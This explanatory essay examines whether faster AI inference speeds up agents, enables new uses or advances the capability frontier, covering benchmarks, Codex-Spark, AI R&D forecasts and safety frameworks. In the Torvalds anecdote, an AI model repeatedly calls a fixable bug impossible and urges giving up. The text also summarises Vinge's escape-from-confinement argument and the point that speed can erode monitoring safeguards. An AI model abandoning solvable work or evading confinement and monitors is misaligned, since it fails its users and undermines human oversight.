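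For everyday coding, with the 41% model share from Zhu and colleagues' logs, the hour shrinks only to 37 minutes, and even an infinitely fast model would leave 35. But the data-analysis tasks that Yuan and colleagues ran spent 96% to 98% of their time in the model. If all of that time shrank 14-fold, an hour would become five or six minutes, less than the nine Cerebras claims. The nine-minute figure is therefore plausible for work that consists almost entirely of reasoning and writing, but far too optimistic for coding sessions with long builds and experiments.

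### Eighteen boots

In August 2026, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, used an AI model to track down a fault that left him with a black screen every time he started his computer. In his note on the fix in the Linux kernel's change history, he calls the search a "debug session from hell". The fix changed one rounding operation from up to down, but finding it took 24 patches that added more and more debugging information, and 18 boots of the kernel.

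The fault was in the driver for an Intel graphics card. The card reserves part of its memory for its own compression data, but the driver rounded the boundary the wrong way and treated two kilobytes of that area as free. At every cold start, a table that the display needed happened to land there, and the card overwrote it. Restarting the display software made the problem go away, so Torvalds had to keep rebooting to study it.

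Nakamura (2026), in *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent's last 18 boots*, sets this session against Cerebras's advertised speeds, and points out that fast decoding doesn't speed up a reboot, a queue of tests or a slow outside service. The point is right, but its size is unknown, because Torvalds gives no timings. Suppose each boot, including building the kernel and checking the screen, took three minutes, 54 in all. If the model wrote 2,000 tokens for each of the 24 patches, GPT-5.6 Sol's two speeds would give a session of 69 minutes or 55, a speed-up of only 1.25. If it reasoned at length and wrote 10,000 tokens per patch, the session would take 128 minutes or 59, a speed-up of 2.2. (Nobody outside knows which model Torvalds used, according to It's FOSS's *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds Just Used AI to Fix a Kernel Bug*.)

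Greater speed also wouldn't have made the AI persistent. Torvalds writes that it told him several times that the problem was impossible and that they should just write a report. It kept adding debugging code and analysing the results only because he insisted. A faster version of the same model, left alone, might have stopped sooner.

Faster reasoning might still have reduced the number of boots. When each experiment takes minutes, it is worth thinking hard about which one to run, and a fast model can compare many possible causes in the time a slow one takes to suggest its first test. That would have helped here only if the model could have thought of the right test at all.

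### More cycles before a deadline

Amdahl's law describes how much sooner an agent finishes a fixed amount of work. If the time is fixed instead, a faster loop lets the agent do more of it. The number of cycles that fit is

cycles = time available ÷ (model time per cycle + tool time per cycle).

An engineer might have 30 minutes to restore a failed service with an AI agent. If the model takes 60 seconds to propose each fix and the tests take 30, the agent can try 20 fixes. If the model becomes 14 times as fast, each cycle takes 34 seconds and the agent can try 52. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of working, the chance of success would rise from 64% to 93%. But if the tests take five minutes, the agent completes five cycles at either speed, and its chance of success stays at 23%. The faster model doesn't finish those cycles much sooner.

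Real attempts aren't independent. A failed test can reveal where the fault is, which makes the next attempt better. An agent can also repeat the same mistake, in which case more attempts don't help.

There is evidence for both. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often with six hours than with two on ExploitGym, where the model can run its attack, see what happens and try again. Abhyankar and colleagues timed two desktop agents, and the one with a limit of 100 steps solved more tasks than the one with a limit of 50. This is only weak evidence that extra cycles help, because the 100-step agent also used a different model and considered several plans at each step.

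Yuan and colleagues report that on one benchmark, the open model Gemma averaged 109 turns per task with its reasoning turned off, and took 786 in one case. It tried to edit files 2,757 times across the benchmark and kept retrying, although 95% of the attempts failed. When it could reason before each edit, it averaged 18 turns. Running the model faster without reasoning would have produced failed edits more quickly. Faster output can offset the time that reasoning takes, so it may be better to use the extra speed for more thinking in each cycle than for more cycles.

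Some repetition is normal, since programmers also change something and test again. In Zheng, Yang and colleagues' software repair tasks, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row in 85% of runs with one model and 97% with the other. One run, though, had 56 such repetitions in a row. Nakamura suggests that an agent should record what it expects each test to show and, after two failures with no new information, try a different test rather than a faster third attempt.

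A fast agent that goes wrong also does more damage before anyone notices. It can change many files and fill the logs in the time a slow agent takes to make its first mistake. This matters most when an agent works on a live system, where nobody can simply discard the results.

### What waiting does to people

Psychologists and engineers studied delay long before AI agents existed. In *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions* (1968), Robert Miller of IBM set out how quickly a computer should respond to different kinds of request. A key press should have a visible effect within about a tenth of a second. In a back-and-forth exchange, the computer should answer within about two seconds, because people have to keep their next step in mind while they wait. Miller thought that after 15 seconds an exchange no longer works as a conversation, and the computer should let people do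 something else. These limits were informed estimates rather than experimental results.

Walter Doherty and Ahrvind Thadani, also of IBM, reported in *The Economic Value of Rapid Response Time* (1982) that programmers completed about 180 transactions an hour when the system took three seconds to respond and 371 when it took 0.3 seconds. The average time per transaction fell from 20 seconds to 9.7. The computer's faster response accounts for only 2.7 of the 10.3 seconds saved. The programmers saved the other 7.6 by entering their next command sooner.

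If that is right, Amdahl's law underestimates the value of speed when a person is in the loop, because it treats the time the person takes as fixed. But a transaction in 1982 was a short command, and completing more transactions doesn't necessarily mean finishing more work. IBM also had a commercial interest in showing that speed was valuable, because it sold the computers.

Today's coding agents mostly exceed Miller's limits. The median request in Zhu and colleagues' logs took 38 seconds, and the median gap before the person's next message was 1.4 minutes. One in ten gaps lasted more than 20 minutes. Nobody varied the delay, so we can't tell from the logs whether people would have replied sooner to a faster agent. People may stay and watch for 38 seconds, but if they expect to wait ten minutes, they will probably start another task and come back late.

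A user's long absence also slows the agent down, because providers keep a conversation in the cache for only a limited time. When a tool's result triggered the next step, 97.5% of the prompt was still in the cache, compared with 84.4% when a person's message did. After a long break, the model may have to reread more than 100,000 tokens before it can answer.

Alderson's threshold is for output speed. He finds 100 to 200 tokens per second fast, and anything above 200 "almost unnerving". This is one developer's impression of text that a person watches as it appears, so we can infer little from it about the reasoning and tool use that happen out of sight.

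### Codex-Spark

OpenAI tested demand for faster interaction in February 2026 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes it as the company's first model designed for real-time coding. It runs at more than 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras's chips, and users can interrupt or redirect it as it works.

OpenAI found that model speed was only part of the problem. It reduced the overhead of each round trip between the agent and the server by 80%, the overhead per token by 30% and the time to first token by half. These savings matter more when the model is fast. If a model writes 200 tokens per step and each step's round trip adds half a second, the overhead is 12% of a 4.2-second step at 54 tokens per second, but 71% of a 0.7-second step at 1,000 tokens per second. Cutting that overhead by 80% would make the faster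 model's step more than twice as fast.

The smaller model is less capable. The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model* gives these results on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.0:

| Model | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | 46.1% |

On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, Spark reached an accuracy similar to the larger model's in two to three minutes instead of 15 to 17. OpenAI estimated these times by adding up the time for generating tokens, processing prompts, running tools and network overhead. The estimates don't include the time a person takes to read the result.

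A quick model could make up for some of its failures by trying again. If every attempt at a Terminal-Bench task had an independent 58.4% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 82.7% of the time, which is higher than the larger model's success rate with one attempt. In practice the gain would be smaller, because Spark will often fail again on tasks it has already failed. Someone also has to notice that the first attempt failed. Spark doesn't run tests unless the user asks for them, which keeps it quick but leaves more of the checking to the user.

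Users were divided. InfoQ's *OpenAI Codex-Spark Achieves Ultra-Fast Coding Speeds on Cerebras Hardware* quotes one who would "happily wait one hour" if the results were better. Another, Nicholas Van Landschoot, measured a speed-up of about 1.37 times in practical use, rather than the 15 times in the headlines. He attributed the larger figure to a comparison with the bigger Codex model set to reason for longer.

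Spark's results therefore can't settle how much developers gain from speed alone, because they also reflect a weaker model.

### When people become the bottleneck

The clearest benefit of a fast agent is that its user can correct it sooner. Suppose a developer asks for a change to a form and the agent changes the wrong one. If the agent takes 16 minutes, the developer may not find out until it finishes. If it takes two and a half, the developer can see a second version after five minutes, plus the time spent checking the first and explaining the mistake. This helps most when people don't know exactly what they want until they see it, as with the layout of a page. It helps much less when the instructions are clear and a test can verify the result.

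An agent running at 1,000 tokens per second writes about 45,000 words a minute, which is too fast for anyone to follow word by word. People can steer it only by looking at short results, such as a changed page or a small edit. OpenAI set Spark to make minimal, targeted edits, which keeps each result small enough to check.

How much speed adds then depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a developer needs two minutes to review each result and write the next instruction. The number of results per hour is the smaller of what the agents can produce and what the developer can check, which is 30:

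| Agents running at once | Results per hour if each takes 10 minutes | Results per hour if each takes 2 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 |
| 6 | 30 | 30 |

A fivefold speed-up triples a developer's output with one agent but adds nothing with six, because the developer is already always busy. A typical engineer on OpenAI's Codex team runs four to eight agents in parallel, according to InfoQ's article on network traffic. For someone like that, faster agents mainly mean keeping track of two tasks instead of six, which may be easier and lead to fewer mistakes but doesn't increase output by this measure.

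The six agents need six independent tasks. If each instruction depends on the previous result, as in Torvalds's search for the cause of the black screen, extra agents can't work ahead, and only the first row applies. Speed then matters most, until the person or the tools take up most of the time.

In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, people accounted for 64% of session time, tools for 21% and the model for 15%, with gaps capped at one hour. Making the model's part 14 times as fast would shorten the sessions by about 13%. Much of the human time presumably went to lunch, meetings and other work rather than careful review, so using the agent doesn't require all of it. Still, a developer who wants to finish sooner may gain more from tests that check the agent's work automatically than from a faster model.

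## Whether large speed-ups create new kinds of use

Developers who already spend the whole day checking results gain little from a faster agent. Companies that sell very fast inference expect larger gains from uses that don't exist yet. Taalas, a chip start-up, builds a model's weights into the circuits of a chip, which then runs only that model. Its first chip runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, at 17,000 tokens per second for one user. In the launch announcement, *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Ljubisa Bajic writes that the service "enables many classes of applications that were previously impractical". OpenAI makes a similar promise for Ultrafast.

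### The threshold argument

Neither company sets out its reasoning in full, but the claim seems to rest on an argument like this:

1. Some uses have a time threshold.
2. A system that takes longer than the threshold has no value for that use.
3. A large enough speed-up can bring a system's response time under the threshold.
4. A difference of degree in speed can therefore become a difference in kind in what people can use the system for.

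Some uses clearly become possible only when a model is fast enough. The snake in RealtimeBench died because its turn took effect one tick too late, and a full-duplex voice model that falls behind its 200-millisecond slices can't hold a conversation. People disagree about how many uses depend on speed in this way.

Many apparent thresholds only reflect convenience and price. Suppose an answer loses half its value with every ten seconds of waiting. It never becomes useless, but cutting the wait from 40 seconds to six raises its value from 6% to 66% of the original. If the service costs 30% of the original value, people will buy only the fast version, so the speed-up will seem to have crossed a threshold. At a price of 5%, they would buy the slow version too. The snake's threshold is real because a late turn is useless at any price.

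Even if there is a threshold, faster output doesn't help when the wait for the first token is already too long, and an answer that arrives in time still has to be good.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng argues in *The Value of AI's Speed Is Underrated* that doing a task faster can bring growth even if the task gets no cheaper, though businesses tend to see AI as a way to cut costs. A lender that decides in minutes instead of days can serve people who need money quickly. Students learn more from feedback that comes within minutes. A team that can test 20 ideas a month instead of one can explore in ways it otherwise couldn't.

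In some of these examples, the service is useful only if it is fast enough. A borrower who has to pay a bill tonight can't use a loan approved days later. But Ng is comparing AI with people who take days, and a model that assesses a loan in 40 seconds serves that borrower almost as well as one that takes six seconds. His examples are good evidence that speed has value beyond cost savings, but they provide little evidence about whether speeding up an already quick model creates new uses.

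### Rules that update as you type

In a blog post on the Taalas launch, David Wolgemuth finds one class of tools that benefits from such speed, in which a person writes a rule in ordinary language and immediately sees how it applies to a whole set of data. He rejects the more obvious uses because chatbots don't need to respond in under a millisecond, document processing can run in the background, and a model with 8 billion weights is too weak to write serious code.

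A fraud analyst, for instance, might write a rule that flags purchases outside a customer's "typical" spending pattern. The tool applies it to 10,000 past transactions and flags 847. The analyst changes "typical" to "last 90 days", and the count drops to 320. At present, people have to submit the rule and wait after each change, so they try a few versions and then deploy a poorly tested rule. If the count updated with every keystroke, as totals do in a spreadsheet, they could try dozens of versions.

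Wolgemuth calculates that 100 checks take 20 seconds at 200 milliseconds each, and a tenth of a second at one millisecond each. He describes the checks as running in parallel, but these times are right only if they run one after another:

| Time per check | 100 checks in sequence | 100 checks in parallel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 ms | 20 s | 0.2 s |
| 50 ms | 5 s | 0.05 s |
| 1 ms | 0.1 s | 0.001 s |

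The checks don't depend on one another, so a hundred copies of a slow model could do them in a fifth of a second. The tool mainly needs a lot of cheap tokens. Even the Taalas chip would need about ten seconds to check the analyst's 10,000 transactions one after another, so the fast version needs copies too.

Wolgemuth partly concedes this. He notes that an ordinary fast service with enough parallel requests gives a "tolerable preview", and that the remaining gap is "UX [user experience], not a new capability". He also lists limits of the Taalas chip. Each record has to be short, and rounding most weights to three bits causes errors that matter little in a total but a lot in a decision about one customer. Changing the model means making a new chip, which takes two months.

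Speed matters more in another of his examples, in which someone editing a chatbot's instructions wants to see 20 test conversations regenerate after every edit. Copies of the model can run the 20 conversations in parallel, but the replies within each conversation have to be generated in order. Five replies of 200 tokens each take 18.5 seconds at 54 tokens per second and 0.06 seconds at 17,000. But the test is informative only if it uses the same model as the finished chatbot, and that model may well need to be more capable than one with 8 billion weights.

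### What counts as a new ability

With the live tool, the analyst can explore many rules in a few minutes, which wasn't possible before. The model still judges each transaction exactly as well as it would at a slower speed, so the new ability belongs to the analyst and the model working together. It also depends on how the analyst works, since someone who writes one rule and never revises it gains nothing.

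In a contest, speed alone can look much more like an ability. Gwern Branwen's essay *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* gives the example of a robotic hand that plays rock-paper-scissors with a high-speed camera. It sees which shape a person's hand is starting to form and makes the winning shape before the person finishes, so it can win every round without any strategy. Gwern draws on control theory to argue that speed, the precision of the controls and the intelligence of the controller can partly substitute for one another.

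But the hand's threshold depends on its opponent. Against an identical hand, it would lose its advantage at the same speed. In a contest, therefore, every increase in speed can help a side win without making either side better at anything else.

Gwern argues that machine thought need not run at a human pace. A fast chip already lets a model write a program in about 1.5 seconds, and Gwern wouldn't be surprised if further improvements cut that to about 10 milliseconds, less time than many messages take to cross a network. These improvements could include programming languages designed for models, chips with the weights built in, and several short chains of reasoning racing in parallel. The 10-millisecond estimate is speculative, and much of the gain would come from pruning and distilling, which change the model.

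Gwern also doubts that anyone would need complicated programs in 10 milliseconds when tens of milliseconds would do. Gwern cares about such speeds because of what they imply for AI in general, since machines no more intelligent than people could still be far faster.

### A thousand times human speed

Gwern's concern goes back at least to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that does what a human mind does, only much faster. His simplest example is a brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a human brain, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces his passage, in which an emulation running 10,000 times as fast as a brain would read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed of a brain, it would do a thousand years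 of intellectual work in one working day.

To a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, the outside world would seem almost motionless. Bostrom imagines a friend dropping a teacup, which takes hours to reach the carpet. (A one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds, which would feel like 75 minutes.) The fast mind has time to order a replacement and read some papers before the cup lands, but the replacement won't be delivered any faster.

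The arithmetic for a thousandfold speed-up is simple. One calendar day contains 1,000 subjective days, or about 2.7 subjective years, where a subjective year is as much thinking as a person does in a year. Waiting stretches by the same factor:

| Event | Outside time | Time for the fast mind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A reply from a web server | 0.1 seconds | 1.7 minutes |
| Restarting a computer | 3 minutes | 2 days |
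| A short experiment | 1 hour | 42 days |
| A colleague's answer the next morning | 16 hours | 1.8 years |

Suppose a project takes 1,000 days of thinking and ten one-day experiments, run one after another. A person needs 1,010 days. A mind that thinks 1,000 times as fast needs one day for the thinking and ten for the experiments, so it finishes the project only about 92 times as fast, because faster thinking doesn't shorten the experiments (Amdahl's law). It could do better by replacing some experiments with simulations, or by thinking hard enough to need only three of them.

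The value of faster thinking depends on the mind doing it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) calls a human-equivalent mind that runs faster "weak superhumanity", and contrasts it with "strong superhumanity", which would differ in more than speed. He asks whether a dog's mind, run very fast through a thousand years of a dog's experience, would ever reach a human insight. He leaves the question open, but the example suggests that it wouldn't unless the mind's structure also changed.

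Vinge treats even the weak kind as dangerous. He argues that people could not safely confine a superhuman machine, and asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Given some years of subjective time, the prisoner could, in his view, surely devise "helpful advice" that led to their release. Ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the masters.

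Today's hardware can already run a weak model much faster than a person thinks. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, puts human thinking at ten words per second. At three quarters of a word per token, GPT-5.6 Sol runs at about four times human speed on the standard service and 56 times on the fast one. The Taalas chip runs Llama 3.1 8B at about 1,275 times human speed, equivalent to three and a half years of human thinking a day. The measure is crude, since people don't think only in words. Still, nobody expects Llama 3.1 8B to produce years' worth of useful research in a day.

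The dog example is a weaker objection when the fast mind can already make progress on its own. Human researchers achieve more in three years than in a day because they learn from their results and build on them. Extra time helps a model that can do the same over long projects, but not one whose accuracy levels off after 16,000 tokens.

### One fast mind or many copies

A thousand copies at ordinary speed also do 2.7 years of thinking in a day, but none of them gets more than a day of consecutive thought. Bostrom calls a system of many cooperating minds a collective superintelligence, and one that can do intellectual work people can't do at all a quality superintelligence. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, he thinks each kind would be best at different tasks at first, but any of them could eventually create the others.

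The guide also compares one fast mind with a group. A group needs work it can divide, loses time to communication, and can't produce any single piece of work as quickly as one fast mind. An individual as fast as the whole group should therefore do at least as well at anything the group can do. A group can still have an advantage because its members have different knowledge and approaches. The guide answers that one fast mind could try different approaches in turn, but any persistent blind spot would presumably affect all of them.

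In the discussion below the guide, one commenter reports that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blames the difficulty of organising and spreading so much research. Others reply that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A single fast mind would avoid much of this organising, but the harder problems that remain would slow it down as much as they slow a large group of scientists.

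### Running speed in forecasts of AI research

AI research is the most disputed case, because faster AI researchers might build better AI researchers. Their thinking could speed up enormously, but their experiments would still be limited by the supply of chips.

In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain has 200,000 copies of an AI coder in March 2027, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. They speed up progress in algorithms only fourfold, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding. By September, 300,000 copies of a better model think roughly 50 times as fast as people, and progress is 50 times as fast. Running speed rises by only two thirds between those dates, while the effect on progress rises more than twelvefold. Most of that increase seems to come from AI that can do all of the research, not just the coding.

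Even in the scenario's earlier period, human supervisors take several days to check what the AI coder does in one. The company can either wait for the checks, which wastes much of the speed, or go ahead without them.

The company also has to choose between running more copies and running each copy faster. *AI 2027*'s *Compute Forecast* estimates that 1,000 of the specialised chips it predicts for 2027 could run 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens per second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. Making each copy 30 times as fast would therefore reduce total output by 93%, from 19.8 million tokens per second to 1.35 million. The forecast uses a setting in between, and predicts that companies will favour speed slightly more in 2028 as extra copies become less useful.

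Other forecasts also rely more on the number of AIs than on their speed. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* describes a possible path from 30,000 AI researchers working at 30 times human speed to 30 million working at 120 times, which is a thousandfold increase in number but only a fourfold increase in speed.

The main objection to all such forecasts is that experiments hold research back. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets it out with a standard formula from economics. If computing power stays fixed while research labour grows by a factor L, and the two start with equal weight, then

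rate of progress = (½ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ρ measures how easily labour can replace computing power. When ρ is negative, each needs the other, and progress has a ceiling. With ρ at −0.2, the article gives a ceiling of about 30, and equal weights give 32:

| Research labour | Rate of progress |
| --- | --- |
| 50 times as much | 4.9 times |
| 1,000 times as much | 10.4 times |
| 1,000,000 times as much | 23.6 times |
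| Unlimited | 32 times |

If this is right, speeding up every researcher a thousandfold would make progress about ten times as fast, which would still mean a decade of progress in a year. But nobody knows the right value of ρ, as the research group Epoch AI acknowledges in a passage the article quotes.

Greenblatt and Lifland give a reason to expect more in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, which compares three imaginary companies with the same total computing power. NormalCorp is an ordinary AI company. SlowCorp has a fiftieth of NormalCorp's working time, a fifth of its staff, and nobody better than today's median researcher. AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's working time and staff, and only world-class researchers.

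Most people would expect SlowCorp to do badly. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of the time or less. If losing that much labour slows progress so much, gaining as much should speed it up by a similar factor, and he estimates AutomatedCorp's advantage at about 20 times. Anyone who expects a small gain has to explain why research today happens to be at the point where losing labour slows progress a lot but adding labour hardly speeds it up.

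The economic formula provides such an explanation. Greenblatt assumes that extra staff get in each other's way, so that 50 times as many people do only about three times as much. That gives AutomatedCorp roughly 160 times NormalCorp's labour, ignoring quality. With ρ at −0.2, AutomatedCorp's progress is 7 times as fast as NormalCorp's, while SlowCorp's loss of labour makes its progress 23 times slower. Greenblatt and Lifland discuss the same effect with wheat, which grows poorly with too little water but gains little from a hundred times too much. They doubt that the effect matters much here, because the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without either labour or computing power becoming useless.

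The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because AutomatedCorp also has more and better researchers. A factor of three in its 50-fold speed comes from working around the clock, not from faster thinking. But under Greenblatt's assumptions, 50 times the speed contributes far more than 50 times the staff.

Some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* have since moved towards the bottleneck view. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), faster coding matters less as computing power for experiments runs short, and further gains come mainly from research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The model predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model did, largely because it predicts less acceleration before then. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier.

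Measurements could narrow the disagreement. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much their progress changes. A company could test inference speed similarly, by giving some AI researchers a fast service and others a slow one while keeping their experiment budgets equal.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

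In August 2026, a long mathematical project shrank from years to days. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Mathematicians had been translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, since 2024 and expected to need years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude finished the translation in 11 days, with 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code.

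The agents wrote about six billion tokens, an average of 6,300 per second over the 11 days. A single agent would have needed three and a half years to write that much at 54 tokens per second, or three months at 750. Anthropic used dozens of agents at once but doesn't give their exact number or speed. If there were 60, each would have averaged 105 tokens per second, so they may also have run faster than a standard service or made several requests at a time. Either way, most of the time saved came from working in parallel.

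Running many copies of the agent was not enough on its own. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, helped to build (DAPLab, 2026). The platform maps which theorems depend on which, so each agent can see what would be useful to prove next. It also stores statements separately from proofs, which lets an agent build on a theorem that another agent is still proving.

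The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* shows that the agents badly underestimated their own pace. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major step, Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening.

The project suited this approach unusually well. Wiles had already found the proof, the work divided into thousands of pieces, and Lean could check each piece without a laboratory or a human referee. An AI company's experiments are harder to speed up because they compete for the same chips, and a training run takes just as long however quickly the agents think of the next one.

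Cutting the time needed to check a proof from years to days may also create a new use, since journals could make such checks a routine part of refereeing before deciding whether to publish. Many agents running at ordinary speeds could achieve the same reduction if the proof divides into enough independent parts.

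## Whether a faster version of the same model advances the frontier

The capability frontier is the most that any existing AI system can do, but this definition doesn't specify how long the system may take. Whether a service such as Ultrafast advances the frontier depends on how much time is allowed.

### Two definitions

"Frontier" can mean the set of tasks that the best model can solve given unlimited time, here called the "unlimited-time frontier". It can also mean the set of tasks that some existing service can solve at a given quality, by a given deadline and within a given cost, here called the "deadline frontier".

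The table applies both of them to GPT-5.6 Sol at its two speeds, with a 3.4-second wait for the first token. The tasks and token counts are invented.

| Task | Tokens needed | Deadline | Solvable with unlimited time | On time at 54 tokens/s | On time at 750 tokens/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarise a lease | 2,000 | 1 week | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reroute a traveller | 2,000 | 10 seconds | Yes | No (40 s) | Yes (6 s) |
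| Diagnose an outage | 60,000 | 10 minutes | Yes | No (19 min) | Yes (1.4 min) |
| Prove a theorem beyond the model's ability | – | 1 year | No | No | No |

With unlimited time, the model solves three of the four tasks at either speed. With deadlines, it solves one at the standard speed and three at the fast speed. No speed-up would let the model solve the fourth task, the theorem, because anything it can solve within a deadline it can also solve without one. Faster serving can therefore move the deadline frontier only as far as what the model can solve with unlimited time.

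The table assumes that no other service already meets these deadlines. If a rival's model can reroute the traveller in six seconds, Ultrafast improves what GPT-5.6 Sol can do without moving the frontier. Cost can also cancel the gain. On GPT-6 Astra, 60,000 output tokens cost $3 at the standard price and $18 on Ultrafast, so a customer who will pay at most $10 gains nothing from the fast service.

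### The case for each

The unlimited-time definition describes the model alone, so a result stays valid when the provider changes its chips or serves fewer people at once. This makes it useful for judging risk, because someone who steals a model's weights can run them on any hardware, and next year's hardware will probably be faster. An evaluator who knows what the model can do with plenty of time has an upper bound on what any later service running the same model can do.

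"Unlimited" can't be literal, though, because a model with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt will eventually succeed if a program can check its answers. At a minute per attempt, it needs about 16 months for an even chance of success, or five weeks if it runs 14 times as fast. Anyone who uses this definition has to set a limit, and speed affects the result only if that limit is on hours rather than on attempts or tokens.

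Defining the frontier by what a system can do before a deadline describes what people can use the system for. This definition also handles extreme cases better than one that allows unlimited time. Under the unlimited-time definition, a model that took a century to answer could set the frontier, and Bostrom's brain emulation running at 10,000 times human speed would be no advance on the brain it copies.

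The drawback is that each combination of quality, deadline and price has its own frontier. A price cut or a data centre nearer to users can advance one of these frontiers, and a company can nearly always find some deadline at which its newest service leads.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements about their faster versions are compatible, though they may appear to conflict. Anthropic says fast mode brings "no change to intelligence or capabilities", which is a claim about the model. OpenAI calls Ultrafast "a new speed class for frontier intelligence", but only the speed class is new, since customers could already use the model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also separates the two kinds of progress in its announcement, crediting GPT-5.6 with "pushing the frontier on what our models can do" and Ultrafast with "more useful work per second".

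The statements would conflict only if a fast service gave better or worse answers than the standard one. A customer with access to both could check this by giving them the same questions and token limit.

### Tests with and without a clock

Most AI benchmarks don't score speed, so they measure something close to the unlimited-time frontier. A model gets the same score on a set of coding problems whether it spends a minute or an hour on each, unless it reaches a limit.

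The time horizon, a measure from the independent evaluator METR, is given in hours but does not measure how fast a model works. It is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR reported in November 2026 that public models reach up to 27 hours. Suppose a model takes three hours over a 27-hour task and spends 90% of that time writing tokens. If it writes 14 times as fast, it finishes in about half an hour. It is then 55 times as fast as the person instead of nine, but its time horizon is still 27 hours. That is reasonable for a measure of difficulty, but it makes the time horizon little help in predicting how soon the work will be done.

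Some evaluations report real time. In RealtimeBench and Gaia2, time keeps passing while the model works, and GPT-5.6 Sol's ExploitGym results depend on whether the time limit is two hours or six. OpenAI reported estimated durations alongside accuracy for Codex-Spark on two coding benchmarks.

Such estimates suggest a way to measure the deadline frontier without rerunning the test at every speed. An evaluator records how many tokens each task took, how long the tools ran and whether the answer was right, then calculates the finishing time at any output speed. A correct run with 30,000 output tokens and 60 seconds of other work takes just over ten minutes at 54 tokens per second and 100 seconds at 750, so it meets a five-minute limit only at the higher speed. The method works only if the environment stays the same while the model generates its output. In a live game, acting sooner changes what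 happens next, so the evaluator has to run the test again.

### What the safety frameworks count as new

Many AI developers publish frameworks that set out when they will test a model for dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve companies. The first element it lists is the capability threshold, an ability that would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards. The frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all use capability thresholds, and none lists a faster serving mode as a reason to test a model again.

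Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to reporting on the risks of all its public models every three to six months. Between reports, it requires a separate analysis when the company releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model it has already analysed for risk. If fast mode doesn't change a model's capabilities, releasing it doesn't require this separate analysis.

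Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) counts two versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same original training run. A later version needs a full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or material performance gains that could undermine the case for accepting its risks. Google DeepMind typically looks for such gains after further training, using benchmark scores and facts such as the model's size. Running the same model faster involves no further training, and untimed benchmarks wouldn't detect the change.

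OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more flexible because it can cover a "significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" if OpenAI's reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. Its examples are releasing the weights, letting customers fine-tune the model and adding significant features.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't list speed as a reason to re-evaluate a model, but a large speed-up could weaken the safeguards. The framework accepts the argument that monitors will catch malicious users before those users do too much harm. If a user can do 14 times as much before being caught, that argument may no longer hold, even though the model has no new abilities. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. The company's announcement of Ultrafast mentions no new risk evaluation.

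OpenAI ran its baseline tests on Codex-Spark because it was a new, smaller model. It concluded that Spark "does not have a plausible chance" of reaching the High threshold in cybersecurity or biology under its Preparedness Framework. The announcement doesn't discuss whether running at more than 1,000 tokens per second changes the risk. The framework ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a model that OpenAI has distilled or quantized from one below the High threshold, unless there is reason to think its capabilities have grown significantly.

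The same is true of OpenAI's highest cybersecurity level, Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the first model to reach it as able to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The description includes no time limit. When OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra on Ultrafast a month later, the model remained at Critical.

### Where speed does count

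All three companies bring time or cost into their thresholds for AI that does AI research.

| Company | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost | Two years' normal progress in one year, plausibly because of automated research |
| OpenAI (Critical level) | A research agent better than any human scientist | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
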